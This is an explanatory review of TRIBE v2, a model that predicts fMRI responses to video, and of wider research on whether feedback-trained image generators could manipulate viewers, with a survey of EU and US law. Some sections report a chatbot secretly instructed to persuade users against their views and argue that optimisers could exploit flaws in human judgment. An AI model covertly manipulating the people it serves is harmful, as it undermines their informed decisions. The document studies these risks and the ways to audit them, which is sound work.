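*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIBE v2, an encoding model from Meta that predicts a viewer's fMRI response to a video from its pictures, soundtrack and transcript. Three pretrained networks turn the pictures, sound and words into features. A fourth network combines up to 100 seconds of these features and predicts activity for each second at 20,484 points on the cortex and in 8,802 voxels in deeper areas, including the amygdala.

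The researchers assembled 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people but used most of these people's scans only for testing. The model learned from 452 hours of scans of 25 people as they watched films, television episodes and short clips or listened to spoken stories. The first TRIBE had learned from four people and predicted activity in 1,000 brain areas, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*. That version won a 2025 competition for predicting brain responses to films, ahead of more than 260 other teams.

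In the best test recordings, from 176 people not in its training data, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, or about 16% of the variation without correcting for noise. A typical individual's scan had half that correlation with the group average, because a single scan is very noisy. Adjusting the model with up to an hour of one person's scans improved its predictions for that person. Accuracy in the deeper brain areas was a third to a half of that in the cortex.

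The model also predicted activity in the expected regions for pictures of faces, places, bodies and words, though still images are unlike its training data. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) notes that users must turn a photograph into a motionless video before the model can process it.

TRIBE v2 has other limits as a tool for designing images. It averages visual features over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that the original evaluation did not test whether TRIBE v2 reproduces the map of the visual field in early visual cortex. The model predicts slow blood signals and does not model behaviour. NEvo's evolving videos show how a search could use such a model, but a model that predicts brain responses to ordinary films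 well may still mispredict responses to the videos the search produces.

### A test on 48 YouTube videos

Meta has released TRIBE v2's weights, so outsiders can score their own videos with it. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) describe a growing practice of using brain models to predict engagement, and test whether it works. They identify their model as TRIBE, the 2025 competition winner, but the weights they name are those of TRIBE v2.

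YouTube publishes a curve for many videos that shows which moments viewers replay most. Sahu and Pandey took the first 60 seconds of 48 videos, including music, comedy and science. For each second, they calculated the root mean square of the predicted activity across all points on the cortex. Viewers often replay openings whatever they show, so the researchers removed gradual trends from both this measure and the replay curve before correlating them.

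The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack did about as well, at 0.040. Using separate brain networks, or cortical regions involved in value and attention, didn't improve the prediction. The replay curves were reliable, so noise in them can't explain the result. The data are about three times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. They also make a correlation above about 0.14 unlikely, and even 0.14 would account for only 2% of the variation in replays.

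In a more flexible analysis, the researchers trained a readout on the predicted activity for some videos and tested it on others, which gave a correlation of 0.47. The average replay curve of the training videos, which required no brain model, did equally well. After the researchers removed trends more thoroughly, the readout's predictions matched a video's own replay curve (0.14) no better than those of unrelated videos (0.15). A developer who skipped these checks could mistakenly conclude that a brain-based score predicted engagement.

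Sahu and Pandey suspect that a model trained to predict typical responses loses the details that distinguish one video's moments from another's. Their evidence is weak, because the link they found between replays and the visual features that enter the model was faint and only borderline significant.

The test also left out the nucleus accumbens, a deep region involved in reward. In earlier studies, measured activity there and in related regions helped to forecast which songs and crowdfunding projects would succeed. D'Ascoli and colleagues report that TRIBE v2 can predict activity in this region, so a score that included deeper areas might do better. All 48 videos were already popular, and replaying a moment is only one kind of engagement. The result is therefore evidence against using a simple cortical score to predict replays, but it doesn't rule out every use of predicted brain responses.

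### How the signals compare

| | Ratings | Clicks | Predicted brain responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Moderate, because people disagree | Very high for each view | No random noise in the prediction, but systematic errors |
| Cost | People have to compare images | Low for a platform with many viewers | Expensive scans to build the model, then minutes of computing per clip |
| Closeness to behaviour | An opinion about a picture | A real action, though a minor one | No link to replays found so far |
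| Dependence on a model that can be wrong | High during training, but people can check the results | Avoidable, because live tests can decide | Complete, unless someone scans viewers |

Ratings are much less noisy than clicks. Detecting a 60% preference for one image over another takes about 194 choices, compared with 161,400 views in the click example at the same significance and power. The two effects are not equivalent, but the gap explains why a small company can train on ratings, while training on clicks suits large platforms. But clicks measure something the platform wants viewers to do, whereas a picture that people rate as beautiful may not sell anything.

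Predicted brain responses are attractive mainly because a developer could use them to score thousands of videos before anyone had watched them. But the scores are useful only if the predictions match real brain responses and those responses are related to behaviour. The YouTube test provided no evidence that both conditions hold.

Developers can also combine a model with live responses. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model fitted to past advertising experiments guides a generator towards promising candidates. A live test then compares them and shows the weak ones to fewer viewers as results come in. The work concerns advertising messages, but the procedure could also apply to images. Xiao and Kreiman suggested the same combination of model and live responses for neurons.

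## What a capable generator could do to viewers: arguments, limits and rules

Companies already train image generators on people's ratings and clicks. The worry is that a much more capable generator, trained the same way, could find pictures that change what people believe, feel or do in ways that go against their interests. That would require four things to be true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

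| Claim | Best evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Images can push responses past their usual range | Designed images drove sites in monkey V4 about 40% harder than natural images did | In people, designed images have not beaten the best photographs in the regions they targeted |
| A generator can find such images from feedback alone | XDream did it using a monkey's spikes | A click carries far less information than a spike count |
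| The response changes beliefs, feelings or actions | Edits led most people to name a different animal, and tuning on clicks raised click rates by a few per cent | The experiments did not measure lasting beliefs or important decisions |
| Viewers and platforms don't notice | People felt they were choosing arbitrarily between faintly edited pictures | The edits that changed most people's answers were large enough to see |

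None of these experiments tested the whole chain, and it is hard for the last two claims to hold together. A change of 2 levels per pixel is almost invisible, but it shifted people's choices by only about 2 percentage points. But a generator makes whole pictures, so the viewer has no original to compare them with. Some harms also don't require concealment. For example, some people can't stop playing slot machines even though they know casinos design them to keep people playing.

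### Do human values have adversarial examples?

Neural networks fail on adversarial images and on inputs unlike their training data, and Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He suggests that people's judgments about what is good or worth wanting probably make sense only within a limited range of situations and may be close to random outside it.

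Dai describes two ways this could go wrong. In the first, an AI system sincerely tries to find out what people want most by searching for the options they rate highest. The search may end at something that exploits a flaw in their judgment, such as a form of entertainment more addictive than any existing game. In the second, someone uses AI to manipulate other people on purpose. Dai thinks attacking is easier than defending, because an attacker can check whether the target now does what the attacker wants. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that.

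A simple model shows what the first argument depends on. Suppose that a person's immediate rating of a picture $x$ is

$$h(x) = v(x) + e(x)$$

where $v$ is the rating the person would give after careful thought and $e$ is an error. Let both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 for $v$ and 0.5 for $e$. If a generator picks the highest-rated of 100 random pictures, the winner's error will average about 0.6 and its considered value about 2.2. If it picks from a million, the error rises to 1.1, but the considered value rises to 4.3. The person is more mistaken about the second picture and still better off with it.

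Stronger optimisation therefore becomes harmful if people's errors grow much faster than the value of the pictures as the pictures become less familiar, not merely because people make errors. Something similar happens to reward models, whose scores can keep rising while the pictures get worse, but whether it happens to people is an empirical question.

One objection to Dai's analogy is that people can reason slowly and notice that something is wrong, which an image classifier can't do. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But both may err in the same direction, for example when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and he doubts that the check would work against much stronger optimisation than other people can apply. The evidence from vision is mixed. Viewing an image for 800 milliseconds instead of 100 did not protect people from edits computed with a robust network.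 A monkey that received feedback for a month learned not to be fooled by most edited faces, but this was possible only because the experimenters knew the right answers.

A deeper objection is that people can't be mistaken about their own values. There may be no correct answer to what someone should want, as there is to what a photograph of a dog shows. Dai replies that if people's judgments become random in very strange situations, it seems wrong to treat the random output as their real values. This resembles the dispute over whether a heavily edited photograph of a dog is an illusion or simply a different picture. Both cases require a standard other than the viewer's immediate response. An obvious candidate is what the viewer would say after more time and information.

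### What the monkey results imply for abstract concepts

One commenter in an online discussion drew a similar argument from Guo and colleagues' finding that monkey IT neurons are about as sensitive as units in robustly trained networks. The commenter reasoned that the human cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a person's concept of "good" is probably about as easy to disrupt as the concept of "dog". An AI system that arranged someone's surroundings to excite the neurons that detect virtue might make those surroundings feel virtuous only to that person.

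This goes well beyond the data, which came from individual visual neurons and brief displays. Two brain areas with similar wiring can still differ in robustness because they receive different inputs and learn from different experience.

The same commenter asked whether people's individual weaknesses would cancel out if a system optimised for the typical response of 100 people. Later work suggests that some effects would survive. Images designed for an average human brain raised activity in new people, and edits to faces worked on monkeys whose neurons had not contributed to the model. But these effects involved broad categories such as faces, which most brains represent in similar places.

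Elsayed and Mozer think the results of their experiments on people raise important questions for AI safety, and they call for more research on how technology affects people as well as machines. They also suggest testing how well a vision model matches human vision by measuring how strongly its adversarial images influence people, since a model whose images have a strong influence probably processes images more as people do.

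### Supernormal stimuli in animals

Animals can respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one it imitates. Biologists call these artificial objects supernormal stimuli. The Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen studied them in birds in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, and Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers tried to sit on an artificial egg far larger than their own.

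The likely explanation is that a simple rule, such as "prefer the larger egg", works well as long as no real egg is enormous, so there was no selection pressure for an upper limit. Activation maximisation finds similar gaps by pushing a feature beyond the range in which the response developed. The comparison supports Dai's argument in that the birds' behaviour changed, whereas most experiments with designed images measured only neurons or button presses.

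But Tinbergen triggered behaviour the birds already had. The giant egg made an oystercatcher direct its normal brooding at the wrong object. Pecking and brooding are also largely inborn and depend on a few visual features, while a person deciding what to buy or whom to vote for draws on memory, other people's opinions and knowledge of who made the picture. The closest human parallels are probably appetites, such as those for sweet food or attractive faces. A generator that exploits these would produce pictures people find hard to stop looking at, which is a more plausible danger than a picture that implants a belief.

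### Eye movements, saturation and differences between people

Laboratory experiments usually hold the viewer's gaze still, but people at home move their eyes, so an edit computed for one view may fail in the next. Eye movements protect viewers more from precise control of chosen neurons than from broad effects. In the monkey experiment, precise control needed a separate edit for each view. But people who could move their eyes freely still showed a small bias when choosing which of two pictures looked more cat-like.

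Neurons also have a maximum firing rate. A common formula for how firing $R$ grows with an image's contrast $c$ is

$$R = R_{\max} \, \frac{c^n}{c^n + c_{50}^n}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum response, $c_{50}$ is the contrast that produces half of it and $n$ sets the steepness. With $n = 2$, a contrast of twice $c_{50}$ produces 80% of the maximum. Doubling the contrast again adds 14 percentage points, and a third doubling adds only 4. A designed image can raise firing by improving the shapes it contains as well as the contrast, but it still can't exceed the ceiling. Many visual neurons also respond less to a picture when it is repeated. A generator that makes a new picture each time would partly get around this.

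The ceiling applies only to single neurons. An image could alter perception by changing the pattern of activity across many neurons while each stays within its normal range.

Differences between people's brains have offered little protection so far, since images designed for an average brain still affected individual viewers. These differences would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wanted a very specific effect on everyone at once.

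### From naming a picture to making a decision

Someone who calls an edited picture of a dog a frog has nothing at stake and no prior belief that opposes the answer. In most important decisions, by contrast, a person already leans one way. Suppose that a choice follows the same rule as in reward models, and that a faint perturbation adds a fixed amount to the score of one option. Adding 0.08 raises the probability of choosing that option from 50% to 52% when the choice is otherwise even. The table shows the effect of the same addition on people who already have a preference.

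| Chance of choosing the option before | After |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 52.0% |
| 95% | 95.4% |

A faint bias therefore matters mainly when people have no preference between the options, though it could still add up across a large platform. If 10 million people each made one such choice, the perturbation would change the number choosing a given option by about 200,000. That would be valuable to a company whose products look nearly identical. The effect would be much smaller for a vote or a large purchase, and the experiments give no evidence that a perceptual bias towards "cat" carries over to such preferences.

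### A check from eight weeks of covert persuasion

The image studies described here include no comparable long experiment, but there is one with text. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants received a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

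| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of covert persuasion on the attitude scale was barely statistically significant, and the change of 1 percentage point was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

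Part of the reason is that the message rarely reached anyone. The chatbot raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on those who received it:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

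The open conversation had an effect about five times larger than this. The weaker effect on each recipient therefore explains a factor of about five in the tenfold gap, and rare delivery explains the remaining factor of about two, although the estimate of 0.07 is imprecise. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words of text naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

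The delivery problem would be smaller for an image generator, since it could add the same influence to every picture. The weakness of brief, incidental messages probably applies to images too, and may be worse for them, because a viewer who objects to a picture gets no reply.

People also noticed the covert attempt slightly, rating the chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did and being less willing to recommend it. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues scored replies with a reward model, and those written under the covert instructions scored higher than those written under the openly persuasive ones. A company that trains on user preferences may therefore have to give up some appeal to make its system more persuasive. With images, appeal and persuasiveness may conflict less, because an appealing picture is often the persuasive one.

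The experiment could overstate or understate how much a chatbot can change opinions. Participants were paid to use the chatbot regularly and knew they were in a study, and opinions on the policy should be fairly easy to change. But the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions, and a company that retrained its model to persuade might have a larger effect.

### Treatment and training

The same methods could help people. The US patent application *Software And Methods For Controlling Neural Responses In Deep Brain Regions* (Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dicarlo, Bashivan and Kar, 2020) describes using a model to create images that produce chosen neural activity without surgery. It covers human viewers as well as monkeys, and one of its claims is for an image that also elicits an emotional response. The inventors had collected people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant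 pictures were and tried to predict them from a network and from recordings in V4 and IT.

Predicting how pleasant an existing photograph will seem is much easier than designing an image that relieves an illness. A treatment for anxiety might need to reduce activity in the amygdala. When Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this activity, their generated images did not do so significantly, though carefully chosen photographs did. Researchers would also have to show that any change lasts after the picture disappears, that patients feel better, and that ordinary pleasant photographs don't work just as well.

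Visual training is closer to practical use, since L-WISE has already helped beginners identify unedited pictures. Learners can also know exactly how the training pictures were made without ruining the effect, whereas such knowledge might ruin an attempt at manipulation.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that manipulate people. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which now lists nine prohibited practices. The newest ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. It carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The same maximum applies to the ban on manipulation.

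For the manipulation ban to apply, several things must all be true. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out how the Commission's guidelines interpret them:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques substantially distort a person's behaviour, by impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
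4. That behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include pictures flashed too briefly to notice and images hidden inside other images. A faint adversarial perturbation could fit the second example. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page adds that harm may build up over time, and that a company need not intend it for the ban to apply. This matters for generators trained on clicks, because their developers may not know why a picture works. The recital exempts lawful medical treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent, and says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

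Here is how the ban would probably apply to some possible cases:

| Case | Would the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop tunes advertising backgrounds on clicks | Probably not | The influence is small and the practice is ordinary advertising |
| A shop hides a faint perturbation that makes one product look better | Probably not | The technique may be subliminal, but one purchase seldom causes significant harm |
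| A gambling site tunes pictures until some customers lose their savings | Possibly | Financial harm counts, but a regulator would have to link it to the pictures |
| A generated video flashes and causes a seizure | Probably not | The harm is physical, but it doesn't result from a distorted decision |
| A clinic shows patients calming images with their consent | No | The recital protects lawful treatment |

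The seizure case shows that the ban protects people's decisions rather than their brains as such. Limits on flashing and Britain's offence of sending flashing images address the risk of seizures.

European media law covers part of the gap in the second case by banning subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. The ban applies to advertising in audiovisual media, so it wouldn't cover a picture that a user requests from a generator.

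The European Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, but they are not binding. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The hardest question for a court may be how much influence is too much. Lawyers often ask how a practice would affect an average consumer, but that test helps little when a system makes a different picture for each person.

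Some critics consider the ban unnecessary. Grady (2022) argues in *EU’s AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* that fears of subliminal AI are unfounded, that other laws already protect people and that the ban would discourage legitimate uses. He was writing about a draft of the Act, before the 2023 experiments showed that faint perturbations shift people's choices. Those experiments don't refute him, because the shifts were tiny and harmless. But the final Act also covers manipulation that people are aware of but can't resist, for which there is better evidence.

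Lawmakers can also ban particular designs instead of judging their effects. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported in November on a draft EU list of manipulative designs. Such a list is easier to enforce, but it can include only known tricks, and an optimiser may find new ones.

### Laws on neural data

Another approach is to restrict the brain data that a designer would need. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have such laws. *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) reports that all four define neural data as information produced by measuring activity in the nervous system. *Your Brain, Their Rules* (Cooley, 2026) describes bills in other states, including some that would let individuals sue.

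These laws differ in what they would cover. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that Connecticut generally requires either express consent or a reasonable need before a company processes neural data, and restricts using the data for targeted advertising without consent. A company that adjusted advertisements using a customer's EEG headset would probably need permission there. Colorado's law covers only data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone, so it might not cover the same headset data. Montana's law excludes non-neural information that companies derive from physical signs of neural activity, which could include pupil size and eye movements.

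None of the four would do much about the methods that companies use most, because clicks and ratings are not measurements of the nervous system. A prediction from a model such as TRIBE v2 isn't one either, at least for a viewer who hasn't been scanned. California explicitly exempts inferred data, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*. A developer could scan a few dozen consenting people, build a model from their data and use it to design images for millions of others. This supports Solove's (2026) view in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data is not enough.

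The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including some uses of neural data. The commission could use that power against a company that lied about how it tuned its images, even if the company never measured anyone's brain.

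### Testing what a generator does to people

Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders audit chatbots by sending them the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether the answers become more political. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so an audit can find it. They also want evaluations to measure both how persuasive the content is and how often persuasive content reaches users.

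An auditor could adapt this to images by giving the same prompts to a generator before and after its developers tuned it on human responses. People would then see a picture from each version and answer a question that the prompt had nothing to do with, such as which politician looks more trustworthy. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52%, with the significance and power used for clicks earlier, takes

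$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}\right)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}900$$

choices. If each person made 96, as in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, about 51 people would be enough, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be alike. That is affordable for any company able to train a generator.

Such a test would catch immediate effects that the auditor thought to ask about. It would miss slow changes over months. It would also miss pictures tailored to individual users, unless the auditor could see what those users received. Developers can also limit tuning directly by penalising drift from the original generator, but this only restricts how far the pictures change, so the changes it allows could still be manipulative.

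The results would also need some protection, because someone could use a large record of which pictures shift people's judgments, and by how much, to train a reward model for manipulation.
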